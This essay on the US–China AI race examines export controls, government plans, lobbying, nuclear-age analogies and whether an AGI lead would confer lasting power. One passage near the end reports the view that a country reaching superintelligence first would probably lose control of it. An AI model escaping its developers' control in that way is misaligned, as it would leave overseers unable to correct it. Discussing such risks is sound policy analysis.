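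Sacks's challenge is a fair test of measures that a company can take alone without losing much ground to rivals, and Anthropic partly met it by letting evaluators in. But it is a poor test of limits on how fast companies develop AI. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to do so alone if it believes that its rivals would overtake it and that the danger would hardly fall. An insincere company would also refuse, so a refusal doesn't show whether a company is sincere.

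Karpf objects instead to the industry policing itself, though he agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and that regulation can change it. Amodei also wants legislation, so the two disagree less about whether to slow down than about how much say the leading company should have over the rules.

### Telling a race from ordinary business

Suppose a company moves a launch forward by three weeks after hearing about a competitor's plans. This is ordinary business if the company had finished its tests early, but it is racing if the company dropped tests that its own staff thought necessary, even if it only wanted to keep its customers. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the launch date alone.

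Several internal records would help to separate them.

- A dated testing plan, compared with the tests that staff actually carried out, would show whether the company cut anything.
- Messages and minutes from the release decision would show whether anyone mentioned a rival, and whether executives overruled the safety team.
- Internal forecasts would show what the company expected to lose by coming second. A forecast of three months' lost sales suggests a market, while one in which the winner keeps everything suggests a race with a finish line.
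- Records of computing use would show whether safety research lost resources when a competitor moved ahead.

Comparisons over time would also help, because a company that cuts corners out of fear of a rival should take more care when that rival is in trouble. The suspension of Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 could be a rough test. If Google had been shortening its tests out of fear of Anthropic, it could have tested for longer during those weeks. If it instead hurried to win over Anthropic's customers, the prospect of new sales would explain its behavior better than the fear of coming second. OpenAI's records would be harder to interpret, because the government was holding back one of its models as well.

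Evaluators embedded in AI companies may eventually see some of this behavior. Amodei wants them to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents and to help assess how companies train their models. With that access, they could discover that a company had skipped a test, but to learn why, they would probably need to read the executives' messages setting the release date. Amodei's description of their role doesn't mention release decisions.

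## Whether the United States and China are racing each other

Government plans, budgets and export rules show that American officials have openly tried to keep ahead of China in AI since at least 2021, though unevenly. China's leaders also want their country to lead the world in AI, and they are competing hard over chips. But little in their plans, spending or rules suggests that they are trying to reach AGI before the United States.

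Published plans can be misleading because a government in a serious race might keep it secret, as the United States did while building the atomic bomb. Researchers therefore need to compare each government's stated goals with what it funds, who controls the computing power, and what it gives up to go faster.

### Stated goals

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, warned that the United States was not prepared to compete with China. According to Transformer, the commission recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. It also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. However much progress the United States makes, it cannot achieve this goal if China progresses just as fast.

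Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, went further in September 2022, saying that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying of China in December 2023, "No way are we gonna let them catch up".

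The Trump administration put the words "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI Action Plan in July 2025, but it defined winning differently from many of Biden's officials, who had feared that China would get to AGI first. Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI policy, said that winning meant a world that ran on American technology. A government that expects AGI to be decisive should keep chips away from its rival, while one that wants market share should sell chips to it.

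China's State Council published its own AI plan in July 2017. It wanted China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan is the best documentary evidence that China is racing, because it sets a date for reaching a particular rank among countries. However, it predates ChatGPT by five years and covers every kind of AI, including translation software and factory robots.

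China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is mostly about adopting AI. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer points out that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent priorities are economic growth and the effects of an ageing population. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) likewise describes Chinese policy as broadening from developing AI to spreading it through the economy.

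AGI appears in China's 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This goal has no date or figure attached, unlike the main goals of the 2017 plan and the AI+ Initiative. The Chinese term also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it may suggest a versatile tool more than a machine that matches people at everything.

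R. David Edelman does not think the race is mainly an American idea. He said on the Brookings podcast that American officials use it largely to justify policies they already wanted, whereas in China it is "more baked into the dynamic". But he agreed with Kyle Chan that the word "race" oversimplifies what the two countries are doing.

### Money and computing power

The US government spends very little on AI compared with American companies. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alphabet alone expected to invest about a hundred times that in 2026.

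*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's January 2025 announcement of 1 trillion yuan in financing for the AI industry over five years. That is about $28 billion a year for the whole supply chain, less than a sixth of Alphabet's planned investment. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, promised at least 380 billion yuan over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

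These sums suggest that China isn't in an all-out race to AGI, but they don't prove it. Chinese companies can't legally buy the best American chips, which explains some of the gap. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that China's focus on adoption suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. But a country with fewer chips might choose that strategy even if it would rather build the largest models.

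A state determined to reach AGI first would probably gather chips and researchers into one programme. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to do this. By the same test, Washington isn't racing either. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026), but the government did not create one. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI and the national laboratories' supercomputers for scientific research.

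### Chip controls and the refusal to buy

In October 2022, the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip designed to fall just within the rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The administration banned sales of the H800 to China a year after the first rules, and Nvidia brought out the much weaker H20.

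The controls show that Washington wanted to stay ahead, but they are weaker evidence that it was racing. They slow China without speeding up American companies. A government might restrict chips to keep them out of Chinese weapons or to gain time for safety work, and it could do either without taking risks with its own AI.

The Trump administration then loosened the controls. It let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, and in December Trump announced that the company could sell China the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's processing power, if the government received 25% of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing. This seems right, at least for a race to AGI. If Trump thought that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, a quarter of the revenue from these sales would be far too little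 to justify helping China. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own, which makes sense if the contest is for market share.

The Chinese government's reaction was even harder to reconcile with a race to AGI. Chinese laboratories were short of computing power, but their government limited their access to H200s, which the United States had agreed to let them buy. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs officials had been told to block the chips, and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. The government later allowed some purchases.

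A supporter of the race view could reply that China was preparing for a longer contest. If Chinese companies bought American chips, Chinese chipmakers would lose customers, and a future American president could cut off the supply. But this plan makes sense only if the race will last many years. If it will be decided in two years, chips that arrive this month are worth far more than a factory that opens in 2030.

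The two governments are clearly responding to each other on chips. Chan told the Brookings podcast that the controls were slowing Chinese laboratories in the short term but had also given Chinese policymakers a strong incentive to build an independent supply chain. Marina Zhang (2026) describes the results as mixed, with higher costs for Chinese companies and tighter limits on hardware.

### What each government gives up

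On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke it, because the order had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same. After agreeing with Xi Jinping on a system for warning each other of AI incidents, Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. Both men cited competition with China as a reason for fewer safety rules, which closely fits the definition of racing.

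The American record has exceptions. The Action Plan also calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and in the summer of 2026 the government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI on security grounds.

China regularly gives up speed for other aims. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment that covers political content before offering a chatbot to the public. Marina Zhang describes a 2026 decision that was a warning to Chinese AI companies not to move offshore or join the American technology system, even though complying would cut them off from foreign money. Courts have also limited how companies use AI to replace workers. In a Hangzhou case that drew wide attention in spring 2026, the court held that a company could not lawfully dismiss an employee simply because AI could do the job.

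The Hangzhou ruling is evidence against the idea that Beijing wants AI adopted whatever the consequences. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing is racing to build AGI, since a government could protect office workers and still pay for a secret laboratory.

### Chinese companies that want AGI

Several Chinese companies do aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said so repeatedly, and so have Zhipu's leaders. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Wu treated AGI as a certainty and only a step toward superintelligence.

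This is strong evidence that the pursuit of AGI is not purely American. Alibaba sells computing power, though, so it has the same commercial reason as its American competitors to promise that AI will become enormously capable. Its roadmap describes the company's plans, and the Chinese government has not adopted it. But if the government decided to race, it could turn to companies that have been working towards AGI for years.

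There was no clear sign of such a decision in the second half of 2026. In October, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They based this on its public conduct, citing among other evidence that AI had not become as secret or as tightly controlled as Cold War nuclear weapons research.

That part of the evidence has weakened. Beijing has advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States and has made it harder for promising companies to leave. Yilun Zhang's *AI Competition Is Becoming a Competition Over Governance* describes disputes over access to models and over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A government preparing for a crash programme would probably take similar steps, though none of this amounts to one.

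### The talks

American and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to begin new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials think the talks could give Washington valuable information about China's advances and weaknesses, so a government that wants to win can also want talks.

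The United States and China held the first session in New York in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

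On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further at a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. On the eve of the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

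The talks are poor evidence on whether the United States and China are racing. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. A promise to limit the size of training runs, with inspectors to check it, would be much better evidence.

### Which contests have two racers

The answer depends on which contest people mean.

| Contest | United States | China | What the record supports |
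|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | Biden's officials feared losing; Trump's disagree about whether AGI is near | One cautious clause in a five-year plan; several companies have it as a goal | A race among companies, mainly American ones |
| Advanced chips | Export controls since 2022, partly loosened since 2025 | Heavy support for domestic chipmakers; limits on American imports | A two-sided struggle in which each government responds to the other |
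| Spreading AI through the economy | A drive to export American technology | Targets for adoption in 2027 and 2030 | Ordinary competition |
| Military AI | Rising Pentagon budgets | Official plans for "intelligentised" warfare | An arms build-up |

Only the first contest has anything like a finish line, but it also has the weakest evidence of a race between governments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, argues that the existing AGI race is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". The US government has sometimes acted as though it were racing China to AGI, but the Chinese government doesn't seem to be in that race.

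### Who promotes the claim

*When the Chips Are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim (April 2026), examines the origins of the race claim and how technology companies used it to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Its evidence includes advertisements, congressional testimony, submissions to the government, political donations and the careers of officials who moved between companies, think tanks and the White House. One of the four also wrote Transformer's article, which is drawn largely from the study and adds interviews with specialists on China.

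According to the article, the claim took hold after the State Council published its 2017 plan. That year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. An official who looked into his claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI".

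In its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in the submissions from Anthropic and Google, and argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security makes regulation almost impossible to defend.

Companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies that suit their own businesses. Anthropic wants strict chip controls so that China can't catch up, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

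This kind of history can show who made an argument and what they stood to gain, but not how often officials would have reached the same policy without lobbying. The study's critics could also point to interests on the other side. Hashim edits Transformer, and the article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. That disclosure probably makes the article more credible, since the article criticises organisations that Transformer's funder supported.

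In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of about three lines into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were defending American values by building it. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

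For example, an Nvidia executive told senators to balance the dangers of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". The head of Deep Media, a company that detects fake videos, warned them against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and wanted to promote AI that strengthened democracy.

Leach gives representative quotations but does not count how often each idea came up, so the analysis can't show that nationalism dominated the hearings. Leach also gives two totals for the number of witnesses, 21 and 16, and counts ten of the 16 as coming from the technology industry. The quotations show senators using the same arguments as the companies they were questioning, but not that the companies changed anyone's mind, because the senators may already have been worried about China.

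A company's motives for claiming that China is racing don't make the claim false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing to AGI, and that an AI company that wants government support would warn of a race 90% of the time if China is racing and 80% of the time if it isn't. Hearing the warning should raise their estimate only to about 33%, because the company would probably have said the same thing anyway. The company's motives are no reason to lower the estimate below 30%. They make its warning nearly worthless as evidence, so answering the question requires looking at what China does.

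### How believing in a race can start one

Even if the Chinese government is not racing to AGI now, it could start because it believes that Washington is. Two episodes from the nuclear age show how a mistaken belief about a rival can lead to a real race.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because Germany had a uranium project and some of the best nuclear physicists in the world.

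By the summer of 1942, however, German officials had concluded that they could not build a bomb in time to affect the war, and they kept their project small, just as the United States was organising the Manhattan Project. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak. The German project cost around $2 million, a thousandth as much.

In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan.

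The American bomb project had also attracted a real competitor, the Soviet Union. In April 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing research on fission, which he took as a sign that they were working on a weapon. The Soviet Union began a small project the following year, which Stalin turned into a crash programme after Hiroshima, and tested its first bomb in August 1949. It would probably have built one eventually anyway, but the American project gave it a reason to hurry and, through spies, much of the design.

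In the second episode, the Cold War case that Emery-Xu and colleagues used to illustrate their model, the United States overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, but it had four in 1961. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

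The highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which would operate any new American missiles. It stood to gain from high estimates and seems to have sincerely believed its own. Officials and executives who warn of an AI race could easily be in the same position.

Photographs from American spy satellites exposed the error, and in September 1961 intelligence officials cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The next month, a senior Pentagon official announced that America was far ahead. A year later, Khrushchev tried to make up some of the difference by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, but he had to withdraw them. The United States kept building despite its lead and had 1,054 intercontinental missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union built up its own arsenal after the withdrawal from Cuba, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Soviet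 generals and weapons makers had their own reasons for wanting more missiles, so the American build-up was probably only part of the cause.

In both cases, the programme continued after new information corrected the mistake. By then, factories, budgets and careers depended on the programme, and the other side had begun to respond.

Something similar may be happening with AI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" of American controls and Chinese retaliation. The clearest effect so far is that American restrictions have greatly strengthened China's push for its own chips. There is less evidence that American talk about AGI has changed Chinese policy. Transformer reports that a participant at a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue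 for safety rules. This is one person's complaint, but it shows how the process could work, since a Chinese official who wants to go slowly now has to explain why the Americans would do the same.

Satellites can't show what the chips in a data centre are doing, so they can't settle this argument as they could the one about missiles. The chips Beijing lets Chinese companies buy may be better evidence. If it suddenly let them buy every H200 they could get, that would be a sign that it no longer thought it had time to wait for Chinese-made chips.

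## Whether being first would give lasting power

People who want their country to race usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage and could keep it. Their argument has four steps.

1. AI systems take over AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. A lead of a few months becomes an enormous lead in capability.
3. The leader turns that capability into military power that its rivals can't resist.
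4. The leader uses its power to stop them from catching up.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so doubts add up quickly. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only a 24% chance.

### How fast AI could improve itself

AI coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies. Rendall and colleagues say this is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion, in which better AI builds still better AI. AI could improve its own software, chip designs and chip production. Software could improve fastest, because improving it doesn't require building new factories.

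Whether progress accelerates depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to develop. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the next three take 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, and an endless series of generations would fit into two years. If each needs twice as much work as the one before, a new generation arrives every 12 months. If each needs three times as much, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

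Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data, but note that AI might find more efficient algorithms, which may not have the same limits. Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, doubts that AI will improve itself explosively while computing power is scarce, because an AI doing research would still have to wait for chips to finish its experiments, even if it thought a hundred times faster than a person.

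AI is also better at some parts of research than others. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which AI research also requires. This weakness may not last. Within six months, the best models in another Epoch AI test went from struggling to beat a difficult strategy game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic level.

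Many AI experts expect technological progress to accelerate greatly once AI outperforms people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. For the best closed models, which nobody outside the company can download, this length doubles every 5.5 months. At that pace, a model with a six-month lead could complete tasks about 2.1 times as long (2^(6/5.5)).

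Now suppose the leader automates its research and progresses ten times faster. Its rival is six months from doing the same and continues at today's pace until then. In those six months, the leader makes five years of progress at today's pace. That multiplies the task length by 2^(60/5.5), or about 1,900.

| | Today's pace | Ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Progress that separates the two | 6 months' worth | 5 years' worth |
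| Longest task for the rival | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Longest task for the leader | 26 hours | 23,000 hours, or over 11 years of full-time work |

The trend may break down long before tasks of that length, so the last figure only illustrates how a gap could grow. But in both columns the rival is only six months behind. Once it automates its own research, it speeds up too, and it reaches the leader's current level six months after the leader did. So in the fast case, the leader has about six months to do something its rival can't undo.

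If progress were faster still, any lead might be decisive. Alexander imagines going to sleep with China six months ahead of the United States and waking up to find that China has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a decisive advantage may require a wide gap. An AI system at capability level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival whose AI was at level 15, but not a rival whose AI was at level 29.

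### How large the leads are now

The easiest lead to measure is the one closed models have over open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so people often use this lead to roughly estimate how far behind China is.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this method. The gap was 64 days when the model came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

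The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capability index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

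Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model was four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open models may therefore be further behind at sustained work, although AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

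On Epoch AI's general index, open models have been 4 months behind on average since January 2026. But an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models on the questions in public tests, so the public results may make followers look closer than they are.

All these figures leave out unreleased models, so if an American company automated its research tomorrow, the measured gap might not change for months. A Chinese company could also have a better model than the one it lets people download.

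The American lead is much larger in computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. Epoch AI traces chips mainly through customs records, which works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. This method shows where chips go but not always who uses them, since a Chinese company can rent a data centre abroad.

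Chinese-made chips have not closed this gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's own Ascend chips has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China has stayed within months of the United States on most tests with about a seventh of the computing power, so having far more chips has not produced a long lead in capability so far. A chip advantage could matter more once AI does the research, because a country with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many AI researchers.

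### Copying and theft

A follower can catch up without repeating all the leader's work. It can train its own model on outputs from the leader's model, or read published research and skip the approaches that failed. This is one reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a large lead would be hard to build.

A rival could also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose highest level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They write that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and that quick fixes over a few months would be very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5.

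Theft would shrink the gap in the fast case above. A rival that stole a month-old model would be behind by ten months of progress at today's pace, instead of five years. The leader's model could do tasks about 3.5 times as long as the rival's could, instead of 1,900 times as long. But the rival would still have to run the stolen model on its own chips. If it had a seventh of the leader's computing power, it would soon fall further behind unless it kept stealing.

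The leader can make copying harder by keeping its best models for internal use, though it then gives up the revenue from selling access to them. A company in an ordinary market could rarely afford this for long, but a government that expected to dominate the world might gladly accept the loss.

### Turning better AI into weapons

The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that good ideas would take time to become military power. An AI might design a brilliant drone swarm, but somebody has to build factories and settle thousands of production details, and then the army has to learn to use the drones. The people involved in these decisions have different goals and knowledge, and greater intelligence doesn't remove that problem.

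In the fast case, the leader might have weapon designs years ahead of its rival's but have had only six months to produce the weapons. Highly capable robots could build weapons faster, but someone would first have to build enough of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

Cyberweapons are different because they are software. Fearon thinks a state could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least briefly, if its AI could disable an enemy's communications while blocking every cyberattack in return, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. The measured gap between open and closed models, six to seven months, matters more for cyberweapons than for any other military use.

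### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the US population but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons, and thousands of extra American warheads don't change this. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the outcome depends heavily on how much risk of nuclear war each side will accept. A country with better AI could therefore still lose to one that cared more about the issue in dispute.

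To escape this situation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed its rival's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets, its chance of destroying them all would be only 13%. If AI raised the chance for each target to 99.9%, the overall chance would be 82%, leaving an 18% risk that at least one weapon survived. The defender could lower the attacker's chances by adding decoys.

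A missile shield would have similar trouble. A rival could overwhelm it with decoys and missiles that change course at random, or avoid it by sending bombs in underwater drones or smuggling them into the country in advance. A cyberattack might disable the rival's command system for a while, but the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before engineers restored the system. Fearon expects nuclear states to respond by isolating their command systems more strictly from outside networks.

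Other analysts think superintelligence might find a way around all of this. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences, disable command systems and outperform anything the enemy had. Nobody can rule this out or put a reliable probability on it, because nobody knows what the weapon would be. Fearon concedes that an AI able to control the minds of generals and political leaders would defeat his countermeasures. But he thinks it makes little sense to race for such power, since people couldn't safely trust even their own government with it.

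Fearon's case is strongest for the weapons that nuclear states have already deployed. New countermeasures, such as smuggled bombs or better hiding places for submarines, could take longer than six months to put in place. The argument also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons, so a leader in the AI race that couldn't conquer China might still be able to overpower most other countries.

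### Stopping rivals from catching up

A leader that can't stop its rivals has an advantage only while its lead lasts. It could try to deny them chips, but the United States has already loosened its chip export controls several times. The leader could also attack its rivals' data centres.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The essay discusses attacks by a state that fears losing the race, but a leader trying to keep its rival behind would face the same difficulty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry more about such attacks, because a strike on one data centre could halt the work there almost immediately. Both claims can be true, since a few strikes might delay a project by months without ending a country's AI industry.

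The leading country could threaten a much larger attack, but a nuclear-armed rival could threaten it in return. Nuclear deterrence therefore makes it harder to preserve a lead, as well as to conquer a rival. Covert sabotage might avoid a confrontation, but the trailing country could use it too, and the leader would have more to lose.

### The atomic bomb and electricity

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, far longer than the three-month lead that Raschka measured, and it gave Washington great influence. But it didn't get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe or stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948 and building its own bomb. In 1946, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused.

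The United States' four-year nuclear monopoly did not bring lasting control, partly because the country produced bombs slowly. It had only about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. American leaders also chose not to start a war to keep the monopoly, which a more ruthless government with a larger arsenal might have done. This case shows that a monopoly can end without lasting control, but not that it always will. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* adds that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

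Alexander thinks even this comparison overstates the value of an AI lead. A country either has a nuclear bomb or it doesn't, but a country two years behind in AI still has a model, just a worse one. He compares AI to the stealth bomber, because America's rivals had planes too, only somewhat worse ones.

Electricity is an even less encouraging example for anyone who wants to win, because being first to invent the technology mattered much less than using it widely and well. In London in 1831, Michael Faraday discovered how to generate a current with a magnet, but by the early twentieth century Germany and the United States were electrifying their industries faster than Britain. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains came decades later, after companies had redesigned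 their factories around the motors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe of general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. But the history of electricity may be a poor guide if AI greatly speeds up its own development, as electric motors did not.

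### What a win would amount to

| Assumption | What the first to arrive would gain |
|---|---|
| Progress stays near today's pace | A few months of better products and military tools |
| AI spreads as electricity did | Little from being first; most of the gains go to countries that use it widely |
| Progress is ten times faster, but rivals can copy or steal models | A shorter lead that depends mostly on having more chips |
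| Progress is ten times faster and copying fails, but nuclear deterrence holds | Great wealth and power over countries without nuclear weapons, but no control over a nuclear rival |
| The leader can also disarm its rivals and stop their AI projects | A decisive strategic advantage |

The leads researchers can measure today best fit the first two rows. The later rows depend on an acceleration that may be starting inside AI companies, where outsiders can't easily measure it.

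A short delay would be disastrous only in the last row, and even then only if the leader kept control of its own AI. Alexander thinks control would be hardest to keep in the case where a short lead matters most. If AI went from slightly above human ability to vastly beyond it overnight, its developers would have no chance to find and fix faults along the way, and the country that came first would probably not control what it had built.

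## The argument that liberal democracies should win

The more power a lead in AI would bring, the more it matters who has it. Many American officials and AI executives say the liberal democracies, led by the United States, should have it. Their argument has five premises.

1. Some country or coalition will be in the lead when AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance of power between states.
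2. The leader will shape the world that follows far more than anyone else.
3. The leader's political system will largely determine how it uses that influence.
4. Liberal democracies would use it better than authoritarian states would.
5. The United States is a liberal democracy and would remain one after it won.

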